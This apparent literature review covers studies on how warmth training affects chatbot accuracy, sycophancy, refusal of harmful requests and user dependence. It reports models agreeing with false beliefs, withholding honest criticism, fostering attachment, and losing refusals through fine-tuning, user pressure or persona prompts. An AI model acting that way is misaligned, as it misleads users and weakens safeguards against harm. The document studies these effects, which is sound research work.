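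The datasets differed more when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who vote on replies to their own prompts, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while participants in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. This fits the prediction, although the two projects also recruited different people and gave them different tasks. A company can therefore reduce the pull towards sycophancy by changing whom it asks and how.

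Harm is harder to predict before training than one would expect from the theory. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 100 replies per setting from each untrained model and found that the initial difference in harm between the two groups of users didn't predict which models would later exploit the vulnerable users. Three of the Qwen models started with no difference and ended with a large one. This doesn't refute the covariance condition, which concerns how well harmful replies score rather than how common they are. But a developer can't score replies that never appear in its sample. It would have to write some harmful replies itself and run them through the reward model. That would show whether the reward favors harmful replies, but not how long safety training would prevent them.

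A model can still learn to agree inappropriately when its reward includes no user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized or played down a particular value. Emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing it down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The deliberate picks included empathy and supportiveness, which developers often want more of when they make a chatbot warmer.

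## Models trained only to sound warmer: accuracy and agreement with false beliefs

Training a chatbot on approval can change both its tone and the substance of its answers, so it can't isolate the effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford instead fine-tuned models on replies meant to differ from the originals only in tone, then counted how many more questions the models got wrong.

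### The Oxford experiment

The researchers took about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly and sorted them into six types (factual, technical, creative, advice, refusal and other). They drew equally from each type to get their 1,617 conversations. Otherwise the models might have become warm only in creative writing, for example, or unlearned how to refuse. GPT-4o rewrote the replies, and the team then fine-tuned five models on them: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

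Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth using GPT-2, a small and much older language model. They used it to estimate how likely each reply would be after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The more the friendly phrase raised the likelihood compared with the distant one, the higher the score. This is a rough measure. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies for empathy. The score matched people's ratings of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of comparisons, while GPT-4o's judgments matched them in 78%. But Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to rate their models' replies, and they found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

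The models then answered questions from four public test sets in their own words, as if a user had asked them in a chat. The researchers reworded medical exam questions to sound like chat messages, so one might begin "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows the average rise in error rate across the five models after warmth training.

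| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The four increases in error rate average 6.8 percentage points, and a regression that adjusts for differences between tests and models gives 7.43. Error rates rose by an average of 60% relative to the original models. The largest relative increase was on Disinfo, where the original models seldom failed.

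The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* compares two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then said that many people believe he did escape and that declassified US documents support the idea.

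### Sad users and mistaken users

The researchers repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user. When the sentence expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When it expressed admiration or deference towards the chatbot, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap.

In another version, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more errors, and the gap between them grew to 11 points, or 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models already made about 7 points more errors when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user.

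The article's abstract gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, and the university's press release repeats it, but all four test averages are below 10. The article doesn't explain how the team arrived at the range. It probably describes individual models under particular conditions, such as one model answering users who are both sad and wrong. The models differed, and in a chart of three of them, the scale for lost accuracy extends to about 25 points for Qwen-32b but only to about 6 for GPT-4o. For an ordinary question without any personal remark, 7 points is a better summary of the rise in errors.

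### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its new style. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school maths problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only these standard tests would have noticed little wrong with four of the five models.

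Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors after warmth training. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But warmth training still raised errors by 7 points after adjusting for length.

The team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So training on rewritten chats doesn't by itself cause the warm models' errors.

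However, this control doesn't rule out the possibility that fine-tuning itself lowers accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7 points and a direct, concise style raised it by 7. The cold models would then match the originals and the warm ones would score 7 points lower, even though warmth had no effect. Testing this would require training a third version on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged.

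Instructing a model to be warm without further training separates the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues put their rewriting instructions into the system prompts of three original models. Accuracy often fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs. The drops were generally smaller than after fine-tuning and less consistent across models and tests. This suggests that warmth causes some of the loss of accuracy, though perhaps not all of it.

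### Training on the same chats without changing the tone

To supply the missing comparison, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites made using the Oxford instructions. The table shows how scores changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points. The MASK score, from the benchmark that supplied the Disinfo questions, here measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true.

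| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Overall, the models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that this happened mainly because the models were trained on long conversations but tested on single questions.

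That is convincing for these models and tests, but the tests differ from Oxford's. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a model that has to pick A or B has little room to soften a correction. In their sycophancy test, the models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time before warmth training, so the training could not have raised that rate much. Fine-tuning of any kind may also harm small models more, as it did Llama-8b in the Oxford study.

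Their next experiment offers some support for the Oxford conclusion. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and made two versions of it. One was warm throughout, and the other varied its tone by task: direct for maths, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the accuracy losses disappeared, even with the warm version, but honesty on MASK still fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three warm models. With the varied tone, it fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Both versions used the same questions, so a mismatch with the tests can't explain the difference in honesty.

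One 7-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward mainly for empathy. In that single run, its TriviaQA accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points, while its maths and medical scores hardly changed.

Together, the two studies suggest that uniform warmth makes models more likely to agree with falsehoods, but that some of the 7 points could be ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Researchers could measure how much by repeating Oxford's open-ended questions on its larger models and comparing the results with those from a version trained on unchanged replies.

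### How emotion affects ordinary models

The Oxford team used five models from 2024 and changed them with only one training method, whereas companies combine several. The questions had answers the researchers could check, unlike most requests for personal advice. Real users may seldom combine a sad remark with a factual question, which would make the problem rarer in practice. But developers of companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations, which could make it worse.

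Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extra warmth training. They used 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first assessed the post as a story about someone else, then replied to it as a message from the user. One poster had recognized a defendant during jury duty as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. A model judged this highly unethical when the story was about someone else. When the user told the same story, the model replied that it must have been a surprising and intense experience, and noted only gently that jurors should be impartial.

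Models omitted between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama) of their critical judgments about a third person when replying to the user. This share rose by an average of 13 points when the system prompt mentioned that the user had been feeling lonely. Mentioning distress added 10 points and mentioning joy added 8, so much of the effect comes from mentioning any feeling at all.

Models sometimes withhold criticism without agreeing. With another 400 posts, about unpopular opinions, users' negative feelings mostly led models to avoid taking a position. When the user was angry, the rate at which GPT-4o moved from disagreeing to taking no position rose by 63 points. The Oxford tests count wrong answers, so they would not have measured this evasion.

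Other results on emotion are mixed. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that three older models often accepted false assumptions in questions about emotional texts, especially when the emotion was moderate. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to test questions. Averaged over the four emotions, these additions didn't clearly reduce the warm models' factual accuracy more than the originals'. MASK honesty improved by 5 to 24 points in all six versions they tested. This improvement may again reflect evasion, because a model that comforts a desperate user instead of writing an article about a faked moon landing doesn't assert anything false.

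### Why warmth and agreement might go together

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that warmth and accommodation occur together in the human text that models learn from. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to spare their friends' feelings, so a model that learns to write like a friend may become less likely to contradict the user. The other is that human raters rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and fine-tuning for warmth strengthens what the model learned from them.

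If the first explanation is right, models should also agree more when they play agreeable characters. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, but the average character agreed less often than the plain assistant. The other four models showed no link, and in the largest of them agreeable characters agreed slightly less often.

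The evidence on whether human raters favor agreement is also mixed. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, people's preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, but a model trained on such ratings may still learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that people chose the more sycophantic of two replies only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a model could therefore reward sycophancy more.

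*The Geometry of Yes* describes an attempt to find the link between warmth and sycophancy inside two models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering either model towards happiness, love and pride made it both warmer and more sycophantic. Steering towards approval-seeking and people-pleasing also increased sycophancy, from about 20% of replies to 80% in Qwen. The two steering directions overlap a great deal, so the shared part was then removed from each. After that, the positive-emotion direction still increased sycophancy, but the people-pleasing direction reduced it, and replies stayed warm. This counts against the idea that approval-seeking is what makes warm models agree, although it is hard to say what each direction represents after the subtraction.

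A simpler possibility is that rewriting the replies changed more than their tone. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them friendlier, the models were trained on softened corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues' spot check of 50 rewrites could have missed this. Even if 3% of all the rewrites had this flaw, a random sample of 50 would contain none about a fifth of the time. Developers who rewrite replies this way would have the same problem, but they could fix it by checking the rewrites more thoroughly.

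These explanations could all be true. Researchers could test the role of ratings by giving the same warmth training to a model that has learned only from text, not from ratings. If its errors rose just as much, ratings would not be necessary for the effect.

### Warm and accurate at once

A reply can be warm and still tell someone they are wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to show more understanding of the poster's view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. The rewrites still scored as more sycophantic on widely used automatic measures, so some of the sycophancy reported in friendly chatbots may be courtesy. The Oxford figures don't have this problem, because they count factual errors.

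A chatbot can seem warm without flattering people. According to *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found replies warmest when they offered validation but stayed balanced. More sycophantic replies didn't seem any warmer, except in conflicts about personal relationships.

Isley and colleagues found that simply telling models to be more receptive can also make them defer more to the user. They avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

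Shi and colleagues' results show how much warmth a developer may have to give up for accuracy. They told Llama-8B to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate. It scored 80% on TruthfulQA and 85% on MASK honesty, up from 74% and 50% with a plain, unemotional instruction. But its empathy score on counselling questions rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. The Oxford instructions raised that score to 4.7 but cut the TruthfulQA score to 58%.

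## Whether warmer models still refuse dangerous requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so warmth training could leave refusal intact even if it reduces accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this with AdvBench, a public set of plainly harmful requests. No model's refusal rate changed by more than about 2 percentage points after warmth training. Four of the five models refused more than nine in ten requests before and after, while Mistral-Small refused about half both times.

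The training data may have helped the models keep refusing, because about a sixth of the conversations contained refusals. GPT-4o made these warmer too, so the models learned from examples of friendly refusals. The team found the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so some were probably about things ChatGPT was unable, rather than unwilling, to do.

### Three experiments with smaller models

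Cheung and Yang (2026) got less reassuring results in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them 300 harmful instructions in ten categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. They measured harmful compliance, the share of these instructions that a model didn't refuse.

The first experiment compared existing collections of conversations, with 1,431 examples from each. EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv contain supportive conversations, and the "Lahnala-style" set follows a method from earlier research on empathy and toxic language. In the last set, users are disagreeable. The second experiment reused the Oxford study's public ChatGPT conversations and its instructions for making replies warmer. The third repeated this with 1,000 conversations about mental health. The table shows harmful compliance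 in percent.

| Experiment | Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original model) | 40 | 60 | 37 | 94 |
| 1 | EmpatheticDialogues | 75 | 88 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 | ESConv | 55 | 44 | 41 | 85 |
| 1 | Lahnala-style | 78 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| 1 | Disagreeable users | 36 | 43 | 34 | 51 |
| 2 | None (original model) | 40 | 61 | 38 | 96 |
| 2 | Warm replies | 49 | 36 | 52 | 56 |
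| 2 | Disagreeable users, unchanged replies | 36 | 32 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 | Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 41 | 27 | 42 | 28 |
| 3 | None (original model) | 51 | 59 | 39 | 95 |
| 3 | Warm replies | 74 | 61 | 25 | 61 |
| 3 | Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 66 | 53 | 8 | 34 |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues made Qwen, Mistral and SmolLM3 substantially less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Llama's compliance fell slightly, from 94% to 90%, but it rarely refused even before training. Training on replies rewritten with the Oxford method raised compliance in Qwen and SmolLM3 and lowered it in Mistral and Llama. Training on the mental health conversations raised compliance by 23 percentage points in Qwen and 2 in Mistral, and lowered it in SmolLM3 and Llama.

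Cheung and Yang counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A warm model that says it is sorry the user is having a bad day and then helps with a fraud would be counted as refusing. A model trained to chat like the people in EmpatheticDialogues might respond with only a shocked question, which would be counted as compliance even though it gives no help. These errors could make warmth training look safer or more dangerous than it is.

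There are other reasons for caution. The original Qwen model complied with 40% of requests in the first two experiments and 51% in the third, although it was the same model each time. In the second experiment, warmth training raised Qwen's compliance with the 300 instructions but cut its rate of harmful replies from 78% to 32% on another test, which included many requests written to get around refusals. The paper also attributes Llama's rates for each category of harm to the second experiment, but they average to exactly the first experiment's rates, so they probably belong to the first.

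### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Like the Oxford team, Cheung and Yang suspect that models learn to give way because warmth and accommodation go together in their training text. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to add conversations in which the chatbot stays warm without giving way.

To choose the type of user for these conversations, the researchers trained Llama on ten sets of dialogues, one for the high end and one for the low end of each of five personality traits. Training on the low-agreeableness dialogues led to the least compliance with harmful requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure while keeping the original request. It also wrote replies that stayed friendly and calm, acknowledged tension and didn't return the hostility.

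Across the second and third experiments, the remedy did better than plain warmth training in 15 of 16 comparisons (four models and two tests in each experiment). Eight of these differences remained significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. The exception was in the second experiment, where Qwen gave harmful replies to 38% of the requests in the other test after the remedy, compared with 32% after plain warmth training. The remedy didn't always restore the original level of refusal. With the mental health conversations, Qwen still complied with 66% of the 300 instructions, up from 51% before training.

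Some of the remedy's benefit may come from adding less warmth. On the GPT-2 measure, Llama and Mistral gained about half as much warmth from the remedy as from the Oxford rewriting. Qwen gained more from the remedy, but neither of its differences in refusal was significant in the second experiment.

Some of the calming replies may have directly trained the models to refuse, although Cheung and Yang describe their method as working without safety labels. Their instructions for writing these replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid agreeing with unsafe framing. Their choice of trait was also partly circular, because they picked it using Llama and the same benchmark on which they later reported Llama's largest gains. The other three models are better evidence, and their gains were mostly smaller.

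Measurements inside the models provide only weak support for the explanation. Cheung and Yang estimated one direction in the models' activations for warmth and another for compliance, then measured how closely the two aligned, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same or exactly opposite). In three of the four models, alignment was lower after the remedy than after plain warmth training. But all the values after training were below 0.06, and plain warmth training also reduced alignment in every model. If alignment caused the loss of refusal, this reduction should have made Qwen refuse more, yet Qwen complied with more of the 300 instructions after warmth training.

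### Why the two studies differ

The table compares the Oxford study with Cheung and Yang's second experiment, which followed it most closely. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five chat models, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one with almost no safety training |
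| Data | 1,617 conversations, with refusals as one of six equal groups | 3,231 examples from the same collection, balanced by type of request |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.0002 |
| Test | AdvBench | 300 harmful instructions, plus 265 red-teaming requests |
| Scoring | GPT-4o, with 235 judgments checked against people's | Search for refusal phrases |

The two studies used different Llama models, which explains their results. Ibrahim and colleagues used the "Instruct" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had safety training. Cheung and Yang say their Llama had little safety training, and it was probably the version without chat training. Training it on ChatGPT's replies could hardly have made it refuse less.

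Model size is a less convincing explanation for the other models, because the Oxford team's smallest model kept its refusals. Differences in training data might explain more, but it is unclear how much the two teams' data differed. Cheung and Yang followed the Oxford procedure and balanced their data by type of request, which would normally mean including refusals, but they say their source data contained no explicit refusals.

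The two studies' learning rates differed by a factor of twenty. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmless examples chosen for being unusual made models more harmful when the learning rate exceeded 0.00005, which is between the two studies' rates. A high learning rate can also undo the protection that refusals in the training data provide. In *AsFT* (2025), two methods that rely on safety examples worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Even if Cheung and Yang's data included refusals, they may not have protected the model.

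### Losing refusals without warmth

Training a chatbot on harmless examples can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples reduced it to between 20% and 22%. In tests with Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more.

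The effect persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. At the learning rate Cheung and Yang used, fine-tuning on Alpaca or on Dolly, a similar collection, raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, and fine-tuning on coding instructions raised it by 15. Fine-tuning on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. None of this training aimed to make the models warmer.

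Both this study and the Oxford study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared directly. After Cao and colleagues trained the model on ordinary instructions, its harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. After Ibrahim and colleagues trained it to be warm, with refusals in the data and a much lower learning rate, it refused as often as before. The tests differed slightly because Cao and colleagues combined AdvBench with another set of requests, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap. So warmth training doesn't necessarily make a model refuse less, and a model can lose its refusals without it.

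Models seem to refuse less often even though they can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the user's request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most harmful ones. Just before the reply began, however, the activations for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

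*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined which harmless data weaken a model's safety. The researchers reworded 100 Alpaca instructions in four ways and paired each version with the original harmless answer. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest versions and 88% of the most suspicious-sounding ones. Training weakened its safety more when it used versions the model had refused more often. Training on the original instructions hardly changed its safety score. Harmless examples seem to weaken safety most when they train the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

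A set of supportive conversations could contain many such examples. Suppose a user says they are furious with their boss and want revenge, and the chatbot sympathizes and keeps talking. The reply may be harmless, but if the original model would have declined to engage, training on that reply weakens the model's tendency to refuse. A developer could look for these conversations by running the original model on every user message and checking where it refuses.

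### Pressure from users and personas set by instructions

AdvBench contains direct requests, but users may also flatter a chatbot or say how disappointed they will be if it refuses. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* with three models they fine-tuned on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary ones. They added a short appeal to each of 296 harmful requests, urging the model to comply and expressing praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. Under this pressure, the models' refusal rates were 8, 25 and 28 points lower than before fine-tuning.

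Ordinary instruction data can also weaken refusal, so the sycophantic replies may not be responsible for the whole drop. But when Wang and colleagues used steering during training to limit the models' sycophancy, it restored more than half of the lost refusal under pressure in the middle-sized model and about 95% in the largest. Refusal of direct requests barely improved, rising by less than 2 points in the largest model even though sycophancy fell by more than 50. A company that tested only direct requests could therefore miss a weakness caused by sycophancy.

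Instructions can weaken refusal without any training. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At the start, the models complied with harmful requests more often than they did without a persona. Later, they played the characters less faithfully, and their refusal rate moved back towards its normal level.

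When the conversation centred on the character, the models increasingly refused harmless requests, such as questions about fictional people, as well as dangerous ones. A test at the start of a conversation could therefore overstate how often the models comply with dangerous requests and miss how often they refuse harmless ones. But playing a villain is very different from being a friendly assistant, so these results can't show how much warmth instructions affect refusal.

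### How much warmth adds

One comparison in Cheung and Yang's second experiment comes close to isolating the effect of warm replies. Two training sets had the same disagreeable users, but one had ChatGPT's original replies and the other had warm, calming versions of them. With the warm replies, harmful compliance was 24 points higher in SmolLM3, 5 to 6 points higher in Llama and Qwen, and 6 points lower in Mistral. On the other test, the warm replies had no consistent effect. Warmth may therefore weaken refusal in some small models, although the phrase-based scoring makes even this uncertain.

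The loss of refusal probably comes mostly from which examples developers train on and how strongly they train. The Oxford result shows that a company can make a model warmer without weakening its refusal of direct requests, at least when the data include refusals and the training is gentle. To find out what warmth adds, researchers could fine-tune the same safety-trained model on warm and unchanged versions of the same conversations, with and without refusals, at both learning rates. They should also test the models with users who push back, which none of the Oxford team's refusal tests did.

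## Trials with people: what users prefer and how it affects them

Training a chatbot to appeal to users makes it worse for them only if they like replies that don't serve their interests. In experiments with simulated users, researchers decided in advance what the users would like. Trials with people can show whether they reward flattery and signs of affection, and the longer ones can show whether that preference lasts.

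### Setting a dose of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotions, claiming to have had life experiences or showing a personal interest. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

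To control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, the team used a steering vector in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. The team then trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During the trial, the team multiplied the vector by a number λ before adding it. Each participant's chatbot had a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and 1 is the friendliest setting.

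Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a chatbot to depart from them. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants with a friendlier chatbot probably also had a more flattering one, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

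### Why first impressions overstate approval

The table compares participants whose chatbots had a positive λ with those whose chatbots had a negative λ. All the differences are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

| Outcome (scale from 0 to 100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
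| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, a decline that the average doesn't show. Ratings for the relationship-seeking chatbots gradually fell, while those for the more distant chatbots rose. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two groups at any point in the month.

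Developers usually collect ratings after one reply or one short conversation, when friendliness has its largest lead. The standard training method amplifies the error from rating so early, because a reply's odds grow exponentially with its lead in ratings. Training that quadruples a style's odds over the alternative when it has an 11-point lead would multiply them by only about 1.7 if the lead were 4 points. Using ratings from the fourth week would therefore weaken the pressure towards friendliness but not reverse it. A reward based on helpfulness alone would have favoured neither style.

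Appeal peaked at a moderate friendliness setting (λ = 0.5), so selecting for user approval may stop making chatbots friendlier before they reach the extreme. But attachment peaked at the same setting. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28. We would expect this rise if companies were selecting for appeal, but the trend doesn't show why they changed their models.

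The differences in the table are probably larger than a company would see when making its chatbot a little warmer, because half of the comparison is with models that the team deliberately made colder than normal.

### Attachment without better health

Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call "separation distress", rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it isn't evidence of a steady build-up. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by their chatbots, especially by the relationship-seeking ones.

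Research on addiction distinguishes wanting something from liking it, because people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. The team sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over time. For 45%, both grew, and for 23%, wanting grew while liking fell, which the paper calls a signal of dependency. Giving 23 people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one led to about one extra case of this pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, one extra case appeared for every 11 people. These cases are signs of a tendency rather than diagnoses, and because everyone was put into one of four groups, someone with only mild changes could count as a case.

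Because people may misreport their feelings, the team also tested behaviour by giving participants the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. 44% did. They had reported more separation distress than those who declined (66 points against 36), which suggests that the survey question measured something real. But people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest at the moderate dose and also high at the coldest setting, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards. The behavioural evidence that friendliness causes attachment is therefore weaker than the survey evidence.

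Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot for a few minutes a day over four weeks had no measurable effect on the average adult's emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The estimated difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Participants felt somewhat better right after talking to the chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

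### Hearing that you are right

A chatbot's agreement with users can do harm that a friendly manner alone does not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared how often people and 11 AI models endorse what someone has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of answers that took a side, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. When Reddit users had voted that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

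The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, seems to be the average of these three numbers. If so, the 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that took no side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so a typical model endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements.

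In three experiments, 2,405 people received replies that either affirmed them or told them they were wrong. In two of the experiments they imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and in the third they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. Affirmation reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 21% in the experiments with imagined conflicts and by 10% in the one with real conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

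Although the affirming replies left participants less willing to make amends, participants rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to consult the same source again.

One of the experiments varied tone separately from agreement. Half of the replies sounded warm and human, and half sounded neutral and mechanical. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Replies that told people they were right misled them as much in either tone, so a company can't fix sycophancy by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

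The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism or reconsidering because of it, rather than from affirmation making them more stubborn.

### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot. The team includes researchers from both the *Science* study and the Oxford study of warmth. They used GPT-4o with different instructions for each version. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. The team ran each of the neutral version's replies through the model again to remove leftover praise.

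In the main study, 1,364 adults in the United States either had 12 conversations over three weeks or used no AI. The topics were choices of doubtful wisdom, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had the following effects:

- People rated its conversations as more helpful and felt better after them.
- Their preference for asking close friends and family for advice, instead of the chatbot, shrank by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot.
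- They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70.
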